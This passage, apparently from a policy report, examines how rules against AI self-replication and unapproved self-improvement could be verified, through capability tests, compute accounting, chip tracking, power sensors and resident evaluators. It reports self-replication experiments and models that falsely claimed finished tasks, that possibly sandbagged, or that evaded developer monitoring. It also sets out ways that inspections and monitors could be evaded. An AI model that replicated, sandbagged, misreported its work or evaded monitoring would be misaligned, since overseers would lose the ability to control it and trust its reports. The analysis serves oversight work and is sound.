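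The best of seven frontier models passed 15 of the 20 families, or nine on the hardest versions. The pass mark was a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, this means

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 > 0.5,

which is true for any *p* above about 6.7%. Such a low mark is sensible in a safety test, since one success may be all that an escaping model needs. Even so, every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and the models struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves.

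The institute infers that a model which can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself. It doesn't claim that a model which can do them all can replicate, because the model might still fail to combine them. If ten steps each work 90% of the time, the whole sequence works only about 35% of the time, unless the agent can repair its mistakes. A developer can therefore use RepliBench to argue that a model is safe only while the model clearly lacks a necessary ability. That argument may not hold for long, because the institute expected better image generators to help models with the identity check, and a model with open weights doesn't need to steal its own weights.

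The October review rated RepliBench as weak evidence against autonomous replication. It found that neither RepliBench nor the Fudan work showed a model sustaining replication under realistic conditions.

In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* combined several of these steps in one test. Agents had to break into a vulnerable test machine and start a working copy there, which could then attack the next machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) called the research the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. Fudan had also claimed a first 17 months earlier.

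Opus and GPT-5.4 installed the weights of an open Qwen model because their own weights were on their developers' servers, so strictly speaking they did not replicate themselves. The Qwen models that Palisade tested as agents succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control by itself.

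Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, studied whether AI models can replicate without a data centre, on cheap devices such as television boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, copied itself or its payload across all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 real television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

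Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. Much of this is fair, because the simulated devices required no login and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, as the devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both facts and described the result as an upper limit on real-world success. They still expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past trends continue.

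In all these experiments, people set the agents up to make copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to showing what agents do unasked. The testers give the agents an ordinary job, balancing the load on a computing service, and in one scenario an automated process keeps shutting services down. This kind of test is more necessary for a rule against copying than for a rule against being able to copy, although an agent's behaviour in a test is only a guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

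### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Self-improvement is harder to test because no single event marks success. PostTrainBench covers one part of the work, the post-training of small models. In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR instead examined whether the company as a whole was improving its models faster, and how much of the change was due to AI.

Anthropic gave METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and its own forecasts, according to the list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's work was therefore closer to an audit of company records than to a capability test.

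The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique also used to score school exams. In a standard form of the theory, a model with capability *C* solves a task of difficulty *D* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

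where *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A statistician estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so two models can share a scale even if they took different tests.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

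The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale is also uncertain, because a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed stretches some parts of it and compresses others. METR's alternative analyses therefore ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

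Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy. With *a* = 1, a model five units above a task's difficulty solves it 99.3% of the time and a model six units above solves it 99.8% of the time, so it takes a great many questions to tell the two apart.

METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times rather than two, and its team was not unanimous. Its judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

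In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because in its controlled experiment in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR (2026) later estimated that AI had begun to save some of the same developers about 18% of their time, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% saving to a 9% loss, and the sample was probably unrepresentative.

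The polls and the doubling are nevertheless compatible. Cotra's rough calculation shows how employees could feel enormously faster while the company's models improved only twice as fast. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the acceleration has to come from better algorithms, which must then improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If finding them depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, labour has to become more productive by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

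### How much access changed the answer

An inspector who looked only at released models might have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that those models' scores could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, whereas the unreleased models make it look like a lasting change in pace.

Private documents also added detail to Anthropic's public claims. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models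 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) had already found fault with Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

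Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking METR's work in the same way. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that the details could show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations. But METR depends on the companies for access, and has said that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry would not run that risk of losing access.

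METR's public tests have a different gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Research needs the kind of judgement that goes into designing a useful evaluation, but people have to grade it, which is slow and invites disagreement.

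### Why a low score may mislead

A model may perform below its ability in a test. In RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. An inspector could easily mistake either behavior for inability.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be harder to spot. To look for it in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model read samples of its work, and researchers checked whatever looked suspicious. They found no explicit cases, but Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging, which the model never mentions in its written reasoning, "could easily go undetected" (quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*). Inspectors could also compare the test score with the company's records of the model's work. If the model fails at training other models in the test but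 does it every day at work, something is wrong with the test.

The company might want a low score too. It could get one by using poor agent software or giving the model few attempts, so inspectors should run the tests themselves.

Even an accurate score goes out of date when agent software improves. If the legal limit had been 40% on PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 5 would have met it when first tested but exceeded it when run in Intology's Locus software. In a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, described in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, one thought that Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Regulators could allow for such gains by setting the limit well below the level they fear and repeating the test every few months.

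Repeat tests work only if someone still controls the model. A company can submit each new version of a closed model, though inspectors would also need proof that the version they tested is the one in use. Nobody can do this for open-weight models, and people who modify their own copies have no reason to submit them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, post-training more than doubled the larger Qwen model's score, which a test of the published version would not have shown.

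Testers could try to improve an open model before its release and judge it by the best version they produce. This is worth doing because the developer can still withhold the weights. But the test only covers the methods and effort available to the testers, while people who download the model can keep working on it for years.

### Which rules a test can support

Of the four kinds of rule, only the capability threshold can rely directly on tests. But a high score is much better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it doesn't. If a model trains a strong successor under fair conditions, its developer can hardly deny that it has the ability, whereas a model that fails may only have needed better software or more attempts.

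The other rules concern what people and machines did. Two companies could run identical models, one with a person approving every new generation and the other with no supervision, and no test of the models would distinguish the two companies. Checking compliance with an approval rule or an activity ban therefore requires records of who started each job, and checking a cap on training compute requires records of chip use. An assessment like METR's could inform a limit on the pace of progress, but it is still too imprecise to enforce one.

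Tests can still help inspectors enforce an activity ban by showing them where to look first. A site whose models are far from being able to do AI research deserves less attention than one whose models can run a whole training project. If the second site's records list no AI-run training, inspectors have good reason to examine the logs, but they don't yet have evidence of a breach.

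## Inspecting known data centres and finding hidden ones

A capability test can show inspectors which developers to watch, but to find out whether anyone broke a rule they need to know what ran in the data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out how one state could establish this about another, even if the other government was determined to hide a violation. In their framework, anyone who owns or uses a large number of AI chips declares the chips and the work they did, including the models, data and code. Inspectors then try to answer four questions:

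- Did the declared work take place as described?
- Did that work comply with the rule?
- Did the known data centres do any other work?
- Do other large collections of chips exist that nobody declared?

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so excellent monitoring of known sites does little good if a state can easily build a secret one.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, states could use any one layer to answer all four questions, so they could combine several in case one fails.

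The framework covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Sampling and power measurements are too imprecise to detect anything much smaller, and looking for it would intrude on small businesses and home computers. An agent that post-trains a small model on one chip in ten hours is far outside this scope and needs separate treatment.

### Counting chips

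The simplest check is to count the chips in each data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that governments keep a register of who owns AI chips and where they are. Inspectors would visit each declared site, compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves chips between visits. They would also monitor the gates, as American and Russian inspectors did under the START treaty on nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart thought most of this could start within a year. The main obstacle is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

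Chips could also report their location remotely. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The chip stores a secret key and uses it to sign the reply. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could keep the key safe from a major intelligence service.

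They expected a secure version to take at least two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed remote reporting by chips among the methods that need more research, at least to meet the standard a treaty would require. It listed physical inspection and power monitoring among the methods ready for use.

### Accounting for chip time

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can check whether the declared work explains all the time those chips were available. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each performing about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, as in the earlier examples. Over 90 days the site can perform

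100,000 × 90 × 3.5 × 10^19 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

If the declared work accounts for 98% of this, the remaining 2% is about 6 × 10^24 operations, as much as 2,000 chips could do in the same 90 days. That is nearly seven times the compute needed to pretrain the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A small laboratory that hid all its work on 100 chips for 90 days would reach only about 3 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the large site's unexplained 2%. To reduce the gap to the laboratory's level, inspectors would have to account for 99.9% of the large site's chip time.

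Some of the missing time will have an innocent explanation, such as chips failing or jobs crashing and having to start again. Power meters help inspectors tell whether chips were idle, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

It is much harder to determine how much work a busy chip did. Baker and colleagues note that chips run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. Inspectors could estimate the efficiency and use it to calculate how many chip-hours the declared operations should have taken. The site in the example has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors assume an efficiency of 40%, the declared work appears to use all but 2% of those hours. The table shows how much time is left over if the operator's actual efficiency was higher.

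| Efficiency the operator achieved | Chip-hours the declared work took | Chip-hours left over | Operations possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 212 million | 4 million (2%) | 6 × 10^24 |
| 42% | 202 million | 14 million (7%) | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 188 million | 28 million (13%) | 4.5 × 10^25 |

An error of two percentage points in the assumed efficiency more than triples the time that could be hidden. Inspectors could guard against this by assuming the best plausible efficiency, but an honest operator with less skilled engineers could not then account for all its time. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. A rival government may not welcome that, because it would improve the other side's data centres.

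Inspectors could also estimate operations from the electricity the chips use. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the chips, so it has its own margin of error. Another option is to compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. Researchers began testing this comparison on real chips in 2026.

### Re-running a sample of the work

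An operator could also hide forbidden work by declaring permitted work that never took place. Inspectors could check for this by re-running part of the declared work. Developers regularly save the state of a model during training. Inspectors would choose two consecutive saved versions at random, repeat the declared training steps from the earlier one and see whether the result approximately matched the later one. For a model that was serving customers, they would re-run a sample of its inputs.

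If 2% of the segments in a declaration are false and inspectors re-run *n* of them chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − 0.98^*n*,

which is about 95% for 150 segments. Suppose the operator saved its work in 10,000 equal segments. The sample then amounts to 1.5% of the site's work, and repeating it would occupy 1,500 chips for 90 days. Shorter segments would make the sample cheaper, though the operator would have to store more data.

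Re-running can fail even with an honest operator, because some calculations come out slightly differently each time. A dishonest operator might prepare data or code that reproduces a result it obtained some other way. Putting the training data in a random order that the inspectors can check defeats many such tricks. This method doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Developers now get much of their progress from that kind of training, so it is the kind inspectors would most want to check.

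The inspectors would need a cluster of chips that both sides trust, so that they can work with the operator's code without being able to take it away. If human auditors have to look at the code themselves, one option is to keep them physically isolated while they work, though they would have to volunteer for this. Baker and colleagues credit the idea to Harack and colleagues (2025). AI auditors would be easier to manage because inspectors could wipe their memory afterwards, but both sides would have to trust the AI.

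### Security features in the chips

Chips could produce much of this evidence. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could record every job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced which model. The chip could also count its certificates, so deleting one would leave a gap. No other layer gives such a detailed record, and it might cover even small jobs.

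Many chips already have some version of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt they would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module, despite its high security certification. The two sides may also distrust each other's chip makers. A flaw in the hardware itself may be fixable only by replacing the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million would cost $120 billion.

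### Network taps

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices, called taps, to the cables and record samples of the data that passes between chips. Training a model and running it for customers produce different traffic, so the samples could expose a job that does not match its declaration. The best place for a tap is between chips, but those links carry around a terabyte a second and use proprietary designs that manufacturers would have to change. Taps between servers are easier to install but record less of what the chips do. Even there, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so it could keep only a small part of the traffic. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

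*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) describes a design that avoids some of these difficulties by monitoring only the connection between the data centre and the outside world. A "Secure Gateway Device", which so far is only a schematic design, would capture this traffic for inspectors to check later. The device would help verify a rule on replication, because a model that copies itself to another site has to send its weights through that connection. It would reveal much less about a successor model that stays inside the data centre.

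### Sensors on the power supply

The sensor layer has the most informative new experiments. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, answered requests with it, or sat idle. Kimpson used recordings of the permitted activities, answering requests and idling, to build a detector that flags anything unlike them, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

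It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. The detectors in two studies from earlier in 2026 had learned from labelled examples of training and other work. They reached 97% and 98% accuracy but did much worse on some disguises they had not encountered before, catching only 43% in the worst case.

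The detector depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings leave out one kind of permitted work, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so inspectors notice the mistake. But if the recordings include training, the detector can miss hidden training, and inspectors get no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the detector by running known training jobs. In Kimpson's experiments, this test exposed some of these failures but not all.

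False alarms would also become a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. At that rate per chip, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour from a site with 100,000 chips. They could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of chips raised them together, because large training runs use many chips at once.

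The more basic limitation is that the permitted work in the experiment included no training, while much of the declared work at a frontier developer is training. A sensor that only distinguishes training from other work would help enforce a complete halt to training, but enforcing a rule against unapproved successors would require distinguishing permitted training from forbidden training, which Kimpson did not test.

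### Slowing the links between chips

Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each group but a very slow connection to everything else. The groups could still run models for customers, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently train one large model together.

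Suppose the outside connection carries one megabyte a second. A group that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs only 4% of that. But groups that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would have to be strict. Inspectors could check it by examining the cables and switches, without seeing any code.

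The limit would do less to stop self-improvement. A group of 128 chips can perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, enough for a lot of post-training. AI agents could also keep doing research, because their code and notes are text, which passes easily through a slow connection. Slow links would prevent a developer from pretraining a large successor at that site, but not from doing most of the preparatory work there.

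### Testing a model whose weights stay secret

To enforce a capability threshold, inspectors need to test a model that its owner will not hand over. They may also want to keep their questions secret so that the owner can't train the model on them. Some chips have a protected mode, called confidential computing, that runs only a program both sides have approved. The owner loads the encrypted weights, and the inspectors load the encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the tested model is the one the owner uses, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights.

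Several organisations have tried this. The AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. In August 2026 Google and an auditing group called AVERI published a test of Google's Gemini model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google never saw AVERI's questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, and the two organisations released no safety score. Google still controlled part of the system that inspectors would have to trust. A company and a cooperating auditor may accept that arrangement, but two rival governments would not.

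### Staff as witnesses

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could set up these layers soonest. A large AI project involves hundreds of people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. All visits would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees would read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether those parts were true. This could expose a false declaration even if the employee did not know about a violation.

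In interviews, inspectors look for contradictions between people's accounts. Whether either method succeeds depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so a government could try to avoid detection by assigning the work to a small, closely watched team.

Automation makes the problem worse. Baker and colleagues warn that AI developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. This matters more for self-improvement than for most other violations, because the rule forbids handing the work to AI, and the more work a developer hands over, the fewer witnesses there are. People would still build and maintain the data centres, but a technician who replaces broken chips would not know who had ordered a training run.

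Baker and colleagues raise the idea of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could have this training removed, but whoever removed it could report this. Relying on such a system to report its own unauthorised self-improvement would be risky, since a system that has escaped its developer's control is also the one least likely to report it.

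### Who decided to start the run

All the technical methods show what the chips did. A rule against AI systems building successors without a human decision also depends on who decided to build the successor. If an engineer and an agent start the same program with the same data, the power use, the network traffic and the finished model will look the same. Inspectors could account for every chip-hour at a site, find that it had trained a successor, and still not know whether anyone had broken the rule.

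Inspectors would need separate records of decisions. A developer could set its scheduling software to refuse any large training job without a signed approval. People would sign with a physical security key that AI agents can't use, and agents would work under their own accounts. For each job, inspectors would compare the approval with the agent logs, which record the commands each agent issued. They could tell from the logs which model wrote the training code, chose the settings and judged the results.

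Compute accounting makes these records much more useful because it gives inspectors an independent list of the jobs that need approval. Without it, a developer could hide an unapproved job by leaving it out of the records.

The research that comes before a training run is harder to trace. Agents that write code and analyse results use chips in much the same way as a model that answers customers, so inspectors probably could not tell them apart with a power sensor. Developers would have to declare internal and customer use separately, and inspectors would have to check samples of both.

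There is also far too much agent activity for people to read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident was so large that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

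Agents have also evaded their developers' monitoring in recent incidents, so an incomplete log doesn't always mean the company is dishonest. Developers should at least store the logs where no agent can change them, and someone has to test whether the monitoring works. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about and that an inspector relying on its logs would also have missed.

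### Resident evaluators

Records like these are much easier to check from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a misaligned model could interfere with its successor while still in internal use. Evaluators based there could watch that stage, ask engineers why they approved a run, and follow up if the answer did not match the logs.

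In September, after Amodei committed Anthropic to resident evaluators and other chief executives expressed support, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter setting out conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for:

- evaluators who are independent of the company and keep full editorial control;
- several organisations with different expertise;
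- openness about methods, findings and the terms of access;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after unflattering findings;
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

Under the letter, companies could redact findings only temporarily and only to protect certain interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property. This rule is stricter than current practice, but it might have allowed many of the redactions that Anthropic made to METR's October assessment, since the company feared the details would help competitors. For a treaty, the evaluators would need to be able to show the unredacted evidence to the inspectorate.

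The first larger pilot began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

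OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Apollo at least has the right to publish the limits on its work.

Apollo's subject is close to the concern behind the red line, but neither Apollo nor Transluce has announced that it will check who approves training runs. Charnock and colleagues mention compliance with limits on the pace of AI development only as a possible later use of resident evaluators. They recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved problems first to the company's board and eventually to a government body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ranks audits in four levels, from time-limited audits at the bottom to continuous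 verification that can withstand deception at the top. The OpenAI pilots are nearer the bottom.

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also become cautious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which used non-public information from several companies, discloses that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This was reasonable for a voluntary first attempt, but an inspectorate would have to compare companies, because each party to an agreement wants to know whether its rivals are complying as well as it is.

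### Looking for undeclared chips

A state could comply at its known sites while training a successor AI elsewhere, or on chips in a hidden part of a declared data centre. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by checking a plant against its design during construction, and AI inspectors could do the same with data centres.

A completely secret site is harder to find. Satellites can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they don't reliably distinguish AI data centres from the tens of thousands of other data centres. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they prefer to track the chips.

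Tracking is possible because very few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce them. Inspectors could register each chip there and follow it through every sale until its owner destroys it, checking a random sample along the way. They could also track the specialised machines the factories need, so that a state could not secretly build its own factory.

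Chips sold before tracking began are a bigger problem. There are millions of them, and no public register lists their locations. Suppose a new register should contain 4 million chips like those in the earlier examples, and inspectors find 99% of them. The missing 40,000 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is more than Anthropic needed to train most of the models it released in 2026, so, as with compute accounting, a high success rate can still leave enough compute for a frontier model.

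Intelligence agencies could help find the missing chips because they don't need the other side's cooperation. They could recruit informants, intercept communications, or look for unexplained demand on the power grid. In nuclear verification, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But these agencies may be unwilling to reveal their sources, and smaller countries would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

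Trying to evade one detection method can expose a state to another. For example, a government could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, as Baker and colleagues point out, but few companies know how to do that, and any of their employees might reveal the project.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers no longer have to put all the chips for a training run in one place. They could split 100,000 chips across twenty sites of 5,000 each, and each site might look like an ordinary commercial data centre. Coordinating the sites over long distances has drawbacks, but the methods are improving. Scher and Thiergart expect states that want to evade a limit on large training runs to consider this option, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

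Baker and colleagues count all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are, because a rule that applied only to large buildings would be easy to avoid. Inspectors could then add up an owner's chips from the register, though they would also need financial records to find out whether several apparent owners were really one. Rented chips need a similar check, because a state could use data centres in a country outside the agreement. Cloud companies already record which customers use their chips and for how long, so they could report customers whose total use is unusually large.

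A distributed run could show up in the outside connections of declared sites, since they would have to exchange updates regularly. Bandwidth limits would slow these exchanges, and inspectors could compare traffic across sites. These measures don't help with undeclared sites, which inspectors would have to find mainly through missing chips and people who know about the project.

The technical methods would fail altogether if a developer could do the same with thousands of consumer devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics chips and leaves open whether they could be used for a violation. Baker and colleagues think such a large network would involve many accomplices, some of whom might report it. This argument is reasonable as long as people have to run the machines, but it would no longer apply if an AI system could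 add machines to the network and manage them by itself.

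## Checking work that needs few chips and a downloaded model

Chip registers, data-centre inspections and resident evaluators all depend on a site or an organisation that inspectors can find. Suppose one person buys a server with eight chips, downloads an open-weight model and sets an agent to improve it. The server draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The agent runs on the same chips, so no AI company has logs of its work, and there are no colleagues to report the project. The model's developer can't withdraw the downloaded copy or find out that someone is changing it.

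No such project has yet produced a model that rivals the best. But agents can already post-train small models on a single chip, and verification is weakest for work this small. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to become infeasible. Engineering work on declared sites does little to help. For example, the gateway device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not cover undeclared computers.

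### Restricting the research itself

If inspectors can't find the chips, governments could ban the research and look for the people doing it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how they might check compliance with such a ban. Scher works at MIRI, which wants an international halt and describes the workshop paper as "early work".

Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban. The likely candidates are research on frontier models and general-purpose capabilities, and perhaps the design of better AI chips. Governments might also ban work that would undermine verification, such as methods for training one model across many small sites. Research close to what is banned could continue under monitoring. An agent that found a much better training method could break such a ban no matter how few chips it used.

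Research leaves fewer traces than a large training run. Scher cites an earlier study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which examined the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. The eight-chip server could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size, and calls such clusters "effectively undetectable".

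The other half took more, so a researcher who wants to advance the frontier will usually need a bigger cluster eventually, and bigger clusters are easier to detect.

The number of people with the necessary skills is also limited. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, though the figure could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one counts. Governments could probably keep track of tens of thousands of people. But Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, so a secret project might still need chips but no longer need rare experts.

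A ban would discourage many people even without good detection. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Those who continued would be the people most willing to break the law, and probably the most careful to hide their work.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

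Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban and groups them by target. Most depend on there being an organisation with staff and records. The last column of the table covers how much each group would help against one person with one server.

| Target | Number | Examples | Use against one person with a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Some, if the person tells someone or buys chips from a seller who reports it |
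| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance approval of research plans | None, because the person has declared nothing |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people ask models to do | Only if the person later uses a monitored cluster |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping capable models and secret methods out of circulation | Considerable before a model's release, very little afterwards |

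Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. The American securities regulator offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. As a model for searches, Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state. No member has used that right, so nobody knows how well such inspections would work against a government that resisted.

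The most promising idea for detecting small-scale research is to review the training code on large, monitored clusters, because someone who discovers a better method on eight chips may need thousands to get the full benefit. Inspectors would check all the training code for relevant methods that nobody had disclosed. Finding one would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, even if the inspectors never found the original server. The check fails if the researcher has access to a large secret site, or if the new method works so well that eight chips are enough.

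Scher also considers using automatic filters to detect AI research in everything people ask models to do. Some companies already filter requests for other dangerous uses. But running a model takes few chips, so the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. A person running a downloaded model at home can leave the filter out.

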